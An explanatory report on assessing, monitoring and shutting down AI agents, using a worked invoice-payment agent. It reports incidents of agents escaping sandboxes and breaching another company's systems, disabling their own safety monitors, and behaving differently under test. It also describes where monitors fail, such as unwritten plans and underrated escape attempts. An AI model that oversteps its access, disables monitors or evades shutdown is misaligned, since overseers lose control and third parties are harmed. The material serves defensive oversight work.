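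The signals come from the payment program, the bank and the supplier list, because a faulty agent's own account of its work may be wrong. The cap on bursts is higher than the $60,000 an hour considered earlier, which would halt the agent during ordinary work, when it pays out $120,000 an hour. Some signals will still cause false alarms. A busy month could bring two genuine new suppliers within an hour, and the company would halt an agent that was working correctly. The company can tolerate this if checking a supplier takes a few minutes, but it should measure how often such halts happen before letting the agent run overnight.

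The last hazard can occur even if the agent makes no mistakes. A crash can cause it, and so can any of the stops in the rows above it, so a company can't assess the risks of running an agent separately from the risks of halting it.

### Tests in a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can act without affecting real systems. For the invoice agent, it would contain an imitation bank and sample invoices, including duplicates and invoices with altered account numbers or hidden instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before it goes into production. They also suggest varying the agent's autonomy, its tools and the presence of other agents, and running the same prompt several times, because one good result may be luck.

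The company should test its controls in the same way. It can cancel the imitation bank credential halfway through a payment run and check that payments stop, then look for any process that tries to restart. The NCSC also advises organisations to keep agents in a sandbox during real use, with controlled connections to whatever the agents need.

A small test can't rule out a high error rate, even if the agent makes no errors. If the invoice agent handles 100 sample invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be 3%, because an agent with that rate would handle 100 invoices without an error about one time in 20. At 60 payments an hour, a 3% error rate would misdirect $3,600 an hour. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, or $120 an hour, the company would need to test the agent on about 3,000 invoices without an error.

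Even 3,000 clean results mean little if the samples differ from real invoices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After an unprofitable first attempt, better models and oversight tools improved its performance substantially in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The agent did well in one setting and badly in the next, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

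The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that small changes of wording can alter the results of current evaluations, and that the evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions. They conclude that these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Their document still recommends extensive testing, which can find faults even if it can't prove that none remain.

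Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and the agencies warn that agents can change their behaviour during an evaluation. That would undermine the calculation above, which assumes that errors are as common in the test as in use. Testing more sample invoices would not fix this. A company can make its tests harder to distinguish from real work, but it will learn more from a small and closely watched deployment.

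Testing an agent is itself risky. In 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A test environment therefore needs to be as well isolated as the finished system.

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by Staufer and colleagues of the technical and safety features of deployed agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. A company that buys an agent can make disclosure a condition of the purchase. It will still need to run its own tests, because the vendor doesn't know which accounts and suppliers the agent will deal with.

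### Deploy, restrict or refuse

Few assessments justify unconditional approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, expanding their access and autonomy as evidence accumulates and reducing both after failures. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to begin by running agents only during office hours, when more people are available to watch them, and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

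The invoice company could start by having the agent draft payments for a clerk to send. In the next phase, the agent might pay listed suppliers during the day, under the cap. It would run overnight only after it had made several thousand payments with an acceptable error rate and been stopped successfully at least once. The company should set these conditions at the outset, before anyone depends on the savings.

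The assessment should also count the cost of restrictions. If an agent makes 60 payments an hour and a clerk needs two minutes to approve each one, approving them all would occupy two clerks whenever the agent runs, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If clerks check only payments to unlisted accounts, and there are three of these an hour at five minutes each, the work takes 15 minutes an hour, which is affordable.

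An organisation should not deploy an agent it cannot stop. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, which it says may involve cutting network access and the connection to the model as well as ending the process. It also advises making named people responsible for an agent's activity in higher-risk uses. If nobody at the invoice company can cancel the bank credential at 3 a.m., the company has a good reason to run the agent only during office hours, however well it performed in the sandbox.

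### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

In the cases so far, the company controls everything it needs to stop, but this changes when its agent deals with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three such situations by the minimum shared governance the parties can rely on.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The invoice company might have one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them, and it can halt both. The planned shutdown is harder if these two start other agents, because the company has to know about those as well.

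Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. For example, suppliers' agents might submit invoices to a company's agent through a common marketplace. The company can withdraw its own agent, but only the supplier or the marketplace can halt a supplier's agent that keeps submitting false invoices. The parties' interests also differ, since a supplier gains if its agent persuades the company's agent to pay early. The assessment should therefore cover the marketplace's rules, including whom to call to halt another party's agent and how quickly they must act.

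In an open environment, agents interact over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The invoice agent might receive messages from agents whose owners it cannot identify. The company can block those messages and limit how its own agent responds, but it may have no one to ask to stop the other agents. Reid and colleagues argue that each of these steps puts controls further out of the deploying organisation's reach.

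For every control in the assessment, the company has to record who can carry it out. If that is another organisation, the company should assume that it doesn't have the control unless the two have an agreement. Outsiders also need a way to reach the company. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for instance by using internet addresses that others can trace back to the owner. A supplier that receives strange messages at night can then report them to someone who can stop the agent.

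### Changes after approval

An assessment describes the agent as it was on the day of approval. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly relies on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that this assumption is less reliable for agents that act and adapt on their own. The original assessment also stops applying when someone in the organisation raises the agent's payment cap or connects a new tool.

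Each change may look reasonable by itself, so reviewers can miss the combined risk. Carlucci and colleagues identify this weakness in their hypothetical AI company, where reviewers examine individual code changes but nobody is explicitly assigned to judge their cumulative effect on the safeguards. The invoice company would have the same problem if one manager approved a higher cap in March, another gave the agent access to the supplier list in June, and neither knew of the other's decision. Together, the two changes would let the agent add a fraudulent account and send it more money per hour than the assessment covered.

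The company can guard against this by giving the approval an expiry date and listing the changes that end it early. The list should include a new model, tool or credential, a higher cap, and another system starting to rely on the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping a register of authorised agents, periodically comparing it with the agents running, and denying access to any that are not on it.

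## How are running agents monitored, and what does monitoring miss?

A register lists which agents may run, but a company needs monitoring to know what they are doing. Suppose that at 2:14 a.m. the invoice agent reads a $2,000 invoice from one supplier and requests a payment to another supplier's account. The payment program logs the time, the agent's identity, the invoice number, the amount and the account. It then applies its fixed rules and sends the money, because both suppliers are on the approved list and the total for the hour is under the cap.

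A few minutes later, an AI model that compares payments with invoices reads the log entry and finds that the names don't match. Its alarm reaches an on-call clerk's phone at 2:20, and the clerk has until 2:44 to recall the payment. Deciding whether to stop the agent is harder, because the agent may be faulty, or one supplier may have bought the other and nobody has updated the list. Neither supplier will answer the phone at that hour, so the clerk might recall the payment, hold any others to the same account and leave the agent running until morning.

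The clerk can do this only because the log entry includes the invoice number. If the program had recorded only that a payment went through, nobody could have matched it to an invoice in time.

### What each kind of monitor can detect

Companies use several kinds of monitor because each examines different evidence. The table compares them for the invoice agent.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it could catch | What it could miss |
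|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Each tool call | A payment to an unlisted account | A payment to the wrong listed account |
| Statistics over a session | The pattern of many actions | An unusual number of payments to one supplier | One wrong payment on a normal night |
| Classifiers on internal activity | Numbers inside the model as it runs | Activity that resembles known examples of deception | Honest mistakes and unfamiliar misbehaviour |
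| Models that read the agent's reasoning | Written reasoning, messages and tool calls | A written plan to skip a check | A plan that the agent doesn't write down |
| Human review | Whatever the other monitors pass on | A merger that explains an odd payment | Most actions, because there are too many to read |

The third kind of monitoring uses activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a common version uses logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. However, a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't access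 its activations and depends on the provider for this kind of monitoring. Anthropic found in published tests that probes that average the signal over a whole text do worse on long inputs, where the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction.

Having a second model read everything an agent writes takes extra time and computing, so developers often use a monitor that needs little computing first and send only what it flags to a better one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system for screening exchanges with a model. The first stage passes suspicious exchanges to the second instead of refusing them, so it can flag many harmless ones without annoying users. Together with other improvements, this design cut the extra computing needed for screening by a factor of 5.4 compared with an earlier classifier, with similar robustness.

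### Predicting violations from a sequence of actions

An agent can leak data through steps that each look harmless. For example, it might read customer emails to summarise them, save the details in a working file, and then email that file outside the company. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor built to detect such sequences. Perez cites the study for its 94.7% detection rate and average warning of 3.7 steps.

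The researchers ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and debugging, repeating tasks to record 357 runs. They scored each step on the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and how reversible its actions were. Fixed rules converted the three scores into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

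Dhodapkar and Pishori then used 285 of the runs to count how often an agent moved from each level to another. An agent at the mild level stayed there on the next step 74% of the time, rose to elevated 13% of the time and went straight to a violation 13% of the time. Applying these proportions repeatedly gives the chance of a violation within the next few steps. This model is called an absorbing Markov chain, which means that the next level depends only on the current one and that the agent can't leave the final level.

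In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but the chance stayed below 5% at every level in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses separate proportions for each task category. It raises an alarm when the chance of a violation passes a set threshold.

On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A monitor that looked for risky tool calls caught 44.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 55.9% of safe runs. An AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. Showing that model the three most recent steps raised its detection rate to only 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

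These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because they may mostly show that some kinds of task are riskier than others. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 runs in the two technical categories did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without examining any actions, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). That is about as accurate as the monitor, which also needed each task's category.

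The definition of a violation is also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their scoring can't inspect the content of an email, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending a summary may still count as a violator. Using a model in which risk never falls, they also calculate that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised forever, but they point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

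The invoice company couldn't adopt these risk levels unchanged. Paying a supplier combines sensitive data with a network connection, so the rules would rate every correct payment as critical or worse. The company would have to define its own levels and count the transitions between them in its own logs. That seems feasible, since the study's predictions improved little after about 200 runs.

### OpenAI's alert and pause procedure

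OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new procedure:

1. Probes check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. Automated investigators examine whatever the probes flag, including tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
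3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. The pause rule described earlier then applies: the teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false.

A fault can last more than an hour even if each step finishes within its half-hour. The first half-hour begins when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, possibly well after it started. The second begins when responders receive the page, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Suppose the invoice company copied the procedure and its monitor surfaced the first bad payment immediately. With 30 minutes to the alert, 30 to decide and five to cut off access to the bank, the agent could still misdirect $6,500, of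 which the company could recall $3,000.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored, though this varies substantially between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much computing the monitoring uses in total.

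By late October, OpenAI had changed the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* reports that OpenAI now skips the probes and uses a reviewing model directly for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewing model checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

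For other work, the probes still screen activity first, and OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what they don't flag. These random checks are better at revealing repeated harmful actions than at preventing a single one. If the probes miss a harmful action, it has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, but if an agent repeats the action 20 times, there is a 64% chance that the reviewer sees at least one instance.

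An investigative agent above the reviewer reconstructs the case. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a further layer for sensitive work compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison can expose an agent whose written account differs from what it did. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that the system can also halt affected work automatically in critical cases. In August, OpenAI had described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal.

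A real alert had tested the procedure on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's report. The agent got its first outside reply at 9:50, the highest-priority alarm followed at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34, more than two and a half hours after the alarm, although the August procedure gave responders 30 minutes. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, reports that an automatic stop failed and engineers had to halt the training by hand.

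Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports OpenAI's finding that the monitors had also underrated the severity of some similar earlier attempts to reach outside services. In some of these, the agent's requests had left the closed environment but had not obtained the information it wanted, and the monitors treated this failure as a sign that the agent had not got out.

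OpenAI's strongest evidence for the expanded system is a replay of the July incident. With the new monitors running, the security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published. By August, OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to make its monitor better at catching the same types of behaviour, so the replay may be weak evidence of how well it catches unfamiliar ones. RBC-Ukraine reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested OpenAI's safeguards for three weeks and found several weaknesses.

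None of these layers helps if the monitor isn't running. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour did not cover the July tests. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that agents later switched off or weakened monitors during internal coding work. A company should treat missing monitoring data as an alarm and keep the monitor's settings where the agent can't change them.

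### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,440 payments a day, is faulty one day in 100, and misdirects 5% of that day's payments. The monitor flags 80% of bad payments and 1% of good ones. It therefore flags about 14 payments on a normal day, all of them wrongly, and about 71 on a faulty day.

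Over 100 days, this adds up to about 1,426 alarms on the good days and 71 on the faulty one. After a single alarm, the chance that the agent is faulty is about 71 in 1,497, or 4.8%. A clerk who halted the agent at every alarm would halt it about 14 times on an ordinary day.

The company could wait for three or more alarms within an hour before considering a halt. A good hour produces 0.6 alarms on average and a faulty one about three. If alarms occur at random around these averages, the rule catches 57% of faulty hours and fires falsely in 2.3% of good ones. But the 100 days contain 2,376 good hours and only 24 faulty ones, so the rule fires about 55 times when the agent is working correctly and 14 times when it isn't. When the rule fires, the chance of a fault is therefore about 20%. Whether that justifies a halt depends on how much harm would come from stopping a working agent or letting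 a faulty one run.

The rule can also be slow. A continuing fault triggers it after an hour and three-quarters on average. With the same 30 minutes to decide and stop, the company would lose $10,500 that it couldn't recall.

A single alarm is weak evidence that the agent is faulty, but it can justify holding one payment. If the monitor checks payments before they leave and the payment program holds any it flags, the loss falls from $6,000 an hour to $1,200, and nobody has to decide whether to halt the agent. On an ordinary day, about 14 good payments would wait for a clerk, who would need 72 minutes to check them at five minutes each.

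Adding a second check makes the alarms much more reliable. Suppose another model reviews each flagged payment, confirms 90% of the bad ones and clears 90% of the good ones. If the company acts on two confirmed alarms in an hour, it catches 65% of faulty hours and has a false alarm in only 0.2% of good ones. The chance that an alarm meeting this rule reflects a real fault rises from 20% to 79%. This is the main statistical argument for layers like OpenAI's. However, the calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the same hidden instruction in an invoice can cause both to make a mistake, the second check helps much less.

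### The limits of human attention

The clerk in this example would clear about 1,400 false alarms for every faulty day. People who watch for rare events tend to notice fewer of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also tend to defer to a computer's judgement, so a clerk may accept a "low priority" label without opening the invoice. The company can measure both effects by mixing test cases with known answers into the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk gets right.

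Even attentive reviewers struggle with the volume of records. An earlier OpenAI system used a model to review tens of millions of records of the company's internal coding agents at work, according to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. At one minute per record, reviewing ten million would take about 83 full-time employees a year. Speed adds to the difficulty, because the invoice agent makes five more payments in the five minutes a clerk spends checking a suspicious one.

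People may also see a danger and fail to stop it. Perez describes how a man became caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Such inaction may be unusual, since Perez cites research that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, but an on-call clerk may be the only bystander.

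In a large organisation, even when staff notice a problem, the warning can fail to reach the people who could act on it. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or how agents were using it, according to OpenAI. The company has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond.

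### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitors that can read these steps generally catch more misbehaviour than monitors that examine only actions, because the same action can serve different purposes. For example, an agent that opens a file of passwords may be repairing a login system or preparing to break into one.

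Researchers disagree about how faithfully a model's chain of thought shows what drives the model. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI expects the expanded monitoring to show what a model's "actual goals are". She points out that other research, including work by Anthropic scientists, has found that the chain of thought does not always accurately reflect a model's goals or motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

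Developers could unintentionally train a model to conceal its reasoning. If they penalise it for writing down a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave out the plan and still cheat. The monitor would then report fewer problems even though the behaviour hadn't changed. Developers can reduce this risk by not grading the reasoning during training, but they give up a direct way to discourage bad plans.

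The July incident partly supports OpenAI's case. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". But the incident can't show how often agents act on plans they never write down. OpenAI has published data and code for measuring how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, so that other developers can track whether monitoring gets worse. It considers the method's long-term reliability an open question.

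Reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the agent does not intend to deceive. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that several models refused a malicious request in writing but later began to carry it out, often starting with apparently harmless steps such as inspecting files. The written refusal did not end the task, because the program running the model kept prompting it for the next step. A monitor that stopped checking after the refusal would miss what followed. The program can prevent this by ending the task when the model refuses.

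An honest mistake is harder to find in the reasoning. If the invoice agent misreads an account number, it may write a clear, sincere explanation for paying that account. Someone can find the error only by comparing the payment with the invoice or the supplier list. The company can therefore raise an alarm over suspicious reasoning, but it should not cancel an alarm based on the bank's records just because the agent's explanation is convincing.

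## How is a planned shutdown designed?

When an alarm leads someone to decide that an agent must stop, they need a shutdown procedure already in place. Machine builders and plant engineers have designed such procedures for decades, and much of their method also applies to agents.

### Stop categories for machines

ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets requirements for emergency stops on machines. IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers machines' electrical equipment and defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot maker Universal Robots' manual, summarises these categories. The table adds an equivalent for the invoice agent.

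| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | The bank credential stops working in the middle of a payment run |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | The agent completes and records the payment in hand, then loses its credential |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The agent pauses and keeps its credential |

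A machine may need power to stop in a controlled way. *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of a robot controller manual on ManualsLib, gives an example in which the robot brakes with its own motors and the controller cuts the power after about one second. According to the equipment maker wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category*, stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine could start moving again.

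ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a person be able to trigger the emergency stop with a single action and that the stop override every other operation. The stop must remain in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. An agent that resumes automatically after a crash would violate the last rule if its software handled a stop as a crash.

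The person who presses the stop button should not have to consider the consequences. The designers must consider them beforehand and make sure that the stop creates no new hazards, if necessary by building in a predetermined shutdown sequence. An emergency stop and a planned shutdown can therefore share one button that starts this sequence. That would suit the invoice company, because a clerk at 3 a.m. would struggle to work out which payments a stop will interrupt.

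### Why plants shut down in sequence

Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause an accident. Perez explains that a refinery or reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Stopping the plant abruptly can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut it down in a fixed order.

Several protective layers back up this procedure. Operators respond to alarms, and if a measurement crosses a threshold, an automatic system of sensors, control logic and valves shuts the plant down. In a common design, this system also moves the plant towards a safe state when the system loses power or its signal. Relief valves and physical containment are the next layers.

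The layers need to fail for different reasons. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with water in the pipes, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers. An automatic shutdown doesn't depend on anyone reading an alarm correctly, but attackers can tamper with its software. In 2017, investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant only because the malware, later named Triton, accidentally shut the plant down.

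Suppose the invoice company can stop payments either in its payment program or by cancelling the bank credential, and each method fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both methods fail one time in 100. But if staff reach both through the same login system, and most failures come from that system, the chance that both fail is closer to one in ten. A third method that doesn't use the login system, such as phoning the bank, adds more protection than one that does.

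A system also has to remain safe after it stops. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive that night, and firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply them, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

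The invoice company could make the same kind of mistake if staff recall payments through the agent's bank credential, because cancelling that credential would also prevent any recall. Staff therefore need their own bank login, and the plan has to list everything else that depends on the agent's access.

### Where a stop can act

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the connections to the agent's tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors those servers use, and the power supply. The table adapts his list to a company that uses an agent, and adds credentials and network connections.

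| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Agent process | The loop that sends requests to the model and the tools | Sub-agents, requests already sent, and any program that restarts the process |
| Tools | Actions through the blocked tool | The agent, which may retry or use another tool |
| Credentials | New logins to the account | Open sessions, unless the service ends them, and payments already scheduled at the bank |
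| Network | Connections to outside services | The process, its local tools, and work that outside services have already accepted |
| Model service | New output from the model | The program, including tool requests that the model has already made |
| Hardware and power | All computing on those machines | Copies on other machines; the logs may also be damaged |

A company should stop an agent at several of these sites, because stopping it at only one leaves something running. The NCSC therefore advises cutting the connection to the model as well as ending the process. A company that buys a commercial stop product should check which sites the product covers.

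The July 2026 incident at OpenAI revealed another site, which Perez notes is missing from his list. The agents communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Blocking such a channel can make it harder for agents to coordinate while staff find and stop them.

The sites also belong to different organisations. The invoice company controls its payment program, but the bank controls the account and the model provider controls the model's servers. Perez argues that the law should require a plan, drawn up before deployment, that binds every party needed to stop the agent. In the meantime, the company can write similar terms into its contracts, including how quickly each party must act and how it will confirm that it has acted.

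### Off-switches in AI chips

Off-switches built into AI chips are only proposals so far. In the designs that Perez cites, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which its manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Computing would stop unless someone authorised it to continue, which reverses the usual default. As of October 2026, none of the AI rules in force that he surveyed covered the chips that models run on. Export controls restrict who may acquire such chips, but not how their owners use them.

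Perez considers the idea a partial answer to the problem of companies judging for themselves when to stop. Someone would still have to decide whether to renew a licence, and on what evidence. It would also be a crude way to stop one invoice agent, because the model provider's chips probably serve many other customers. But the invoice company can apply the same idea in software, by giving its own agents permissions that expire unless someone renews them.

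### Graded responses

Most alarms are false, so a company needs responses that are milder than a shutdown. The mildest is a pause, which halts the agent but leaves its credentials in place, much as a category 2 stop halts a machine but leaves its power on. A pause suits a quick check, such as a phone call about one odd payment. It is the wrong response to a suspected hijacking, because an attacker who gets around the pause can still use the agent's credentials.

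Read-only access lets the invoice agent keep reading invoices and preparing payments but prevents it from sending them. Little work is lost, and a clerk can send the urgent payments. Requiring approval for every payment lets more payments go out. A clerk who spends two minutes on each can approve 30 an hour, half the agent's usual volume. However, the clerk's attention will fade, so this works better for an hour than for a week.

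A company with several agents can stop only the one that seems faulty. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, the first can keep working while the second is stopped. Stopping all of them makes sense when staff can't tell which agent is at fault, or when the faulty agent's output has already reached the others.

ISO describes this choice in terms of a stop button's "span of control", meaning how much of the machine it stops. Each button should normally stop the whole machine. Designers may divide the machine into sections if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but operators must then be able to see what each button covers. For the invoice company, a button labelled "all payments" is better than one labelled with an agent's internal name, which the night clerk may not recognise.

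Each milder response also needs a deadline for someone to review it. If staff pause the agent at 8 p.m. on Friday and forget about it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 3,600 invoices will have piled up.

### Shutting down the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent now coordinates three sub-agents, which are agents that it starts to do parts of its work. One reads invoices, one matches them to orders and one requests payments. Together they still make 60 payments an hour and misdirect 5% of them. At 3 a.m. the on-call clerk receives approval to stop them and begins the planned shutdown:

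1. Block new payments. The payment program refuses every new request within seconds. This comes first because the fault costs $100 a minute, and because the clerk can easily lift the block if the alarm turns out to be false.
2. Revoke the agents' credentials for the bank, the email system and the supplier list, and end any open sessions. The block covers only requests that pass through the payment program, while a copied credential could work from anywhere.
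3. Stop the coordinating agent and its sub-agents. The clerk first disables the function that launches agents. Otherwise, the coordinating agent may mistake a stopped sub-agent for a crashed one and start a replacement.
4. Cancel queued work. The bank will make any payments that the agents have scheduled for later dates, even though the agents are no longer running. If 40 are waiting, they are worth $80,000 and about two are wrong.
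5. Recall recent payments. The last 30, worth $60,000, are still within the recall window. Checking them at five minutes each would take two and a half hours, so the clerk recalls them all, and staff pay the correct ones again later.
6. Preserve the logs. Staff copy the records from the agents, the payment program and the bank, together with the agents' working files, to storage that the agents can't reach. They do this before anyone restarts or deletes a server.
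7. Hand over to staff. The clerk prepares a list of invoices sorted into paid, recalled, unpaid and uncertain, with the urgent suppliers at the top.
8. Check for continuing activity. Staff look for new payments on the bank statement, agents that reappear and attempts to use the revoked credentials. Such an attempt suggests that a copy is still running somewhere. If any of the company's automatic jobs run once a day, staff need to keep watching for at least a day.
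9. Set the conditions for a restart, and keep the agents off until a named person confirms that the company has met them.

The steps are numbered to show which depend on earlier ones, but staff don't have to finish each step before starting the next. Steps 2 to 4 might take one clerk 12 minutes. If the recalls waited that long, 12 payments would leave the recall window, at an average loss of $1,200. A second person should start the recalls as soon as the block is in place. A clerk working alone with an agent that is merely faulty could reasonably do the recalls second.

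If the bank has rejected a recall and a clerk pays the invoice again, the correct supplier receives the money twice. The clerk should confirm the result of each recall with the bank before sending another payment.

### When the agent may be hostile

This sequence assumes that the agent isn't working against the shutdown. If an attacker may have hijacked the agent, or the model may be trying to avoid being shut down, stopping it quickly matters more than following the steps in order.

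Staff block payments, revoke credentials and cut the network connection at the same time, without warning the suspect agent or letting it finish a payment it has started. They stop every agent in the group, because the suspect agent may have passed instructions to the others. They also treat every credential the agents could read as stolen, including those for accounts the agents never used. They phone the bank rather than email it, because a hijacked agent with access to the company's email could read or forge messages.

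Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct events. Staff can instead disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running until a specialist has copied its memory.

An abrupt stop takes more work to clean up. Suppose the extra work costs $500 in staff time. In the ordinary sequence, a hostile agent might use the five minutes before its bank credential stops working to send $50,000 by a route that the payment program doesn't control. Cutting everything at once is then cheaper on average if the chance that the agent is hostile is more than 1%. For an agent that only moves money, staff who can't rule out an attack should therefore usually choose the abrupt stop. The comparison changes when an agent runs a chemical process, because an abrupt stop could injure people.

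### Stopping sub-agents

If the coordinating agent has to pass a stop order to its sub-agents, the order may never arrive, because the model may leave it out or the agent may already have crashed. It is safer for ordinary software to send the order directly, using a register that lists every running agent and which agent started it. That software must verify who issued the order, because an impostor could otherwise halt an agent that was working correctly.

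Each agent's program should confirm that it has stopped, and the clerk should see which ones have not. People who get no confirmation may improvise. When smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they saw no response and couldn't open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A clerk who doesn't know whether a stop has worked might pull a server's plug and destroy the logs.

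The payment program can also check before each payment whether the company has stopped the group. A sub-agent that never receives the order to stop may keep running, but it won't be able to pay anyone.

Limiting the number of sub-agents makes the register easier to keep accurate. If every agent may start three more, a group with three levels can contain up to 13 agents, and one with five levels up to 121. Reid and colleagues list populations of replicating agents among the failures that concern safety researchers. A company can guard against this by letting only the coordinating agent start others, up to a fixed number.

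### Time limits and lost contact

A sub-agent that continues to run after its coordinating agent has stopped is called an orphan. Orphans can be hard to find, because no other agent is waiting for their results. A time limit stops them even if they are missing from the register. For example, each sub-agent could have a credential that expires after ten minutes unless the company's software renews it.

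If the stop order reached none of the sub-agents and the payment block also failed, the sub-agents would keep misdirecting $100 a minute until their credentials expired. With a ten-minute limit, the extra loss would be at most $1,000, and about $500 on average if the stop came at a random point in the ten minutes. A one-minute limit would cut the maximum to $100, but any interruption to the renewal service longer than a minute would also halt agents that were working correctly.

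Short-lived credentials are especially useful when a sub-agent runs on another organisation's platform. The company may be unable to end the process there, but it can refuse to renew the sub-agent's credential for its own systems.

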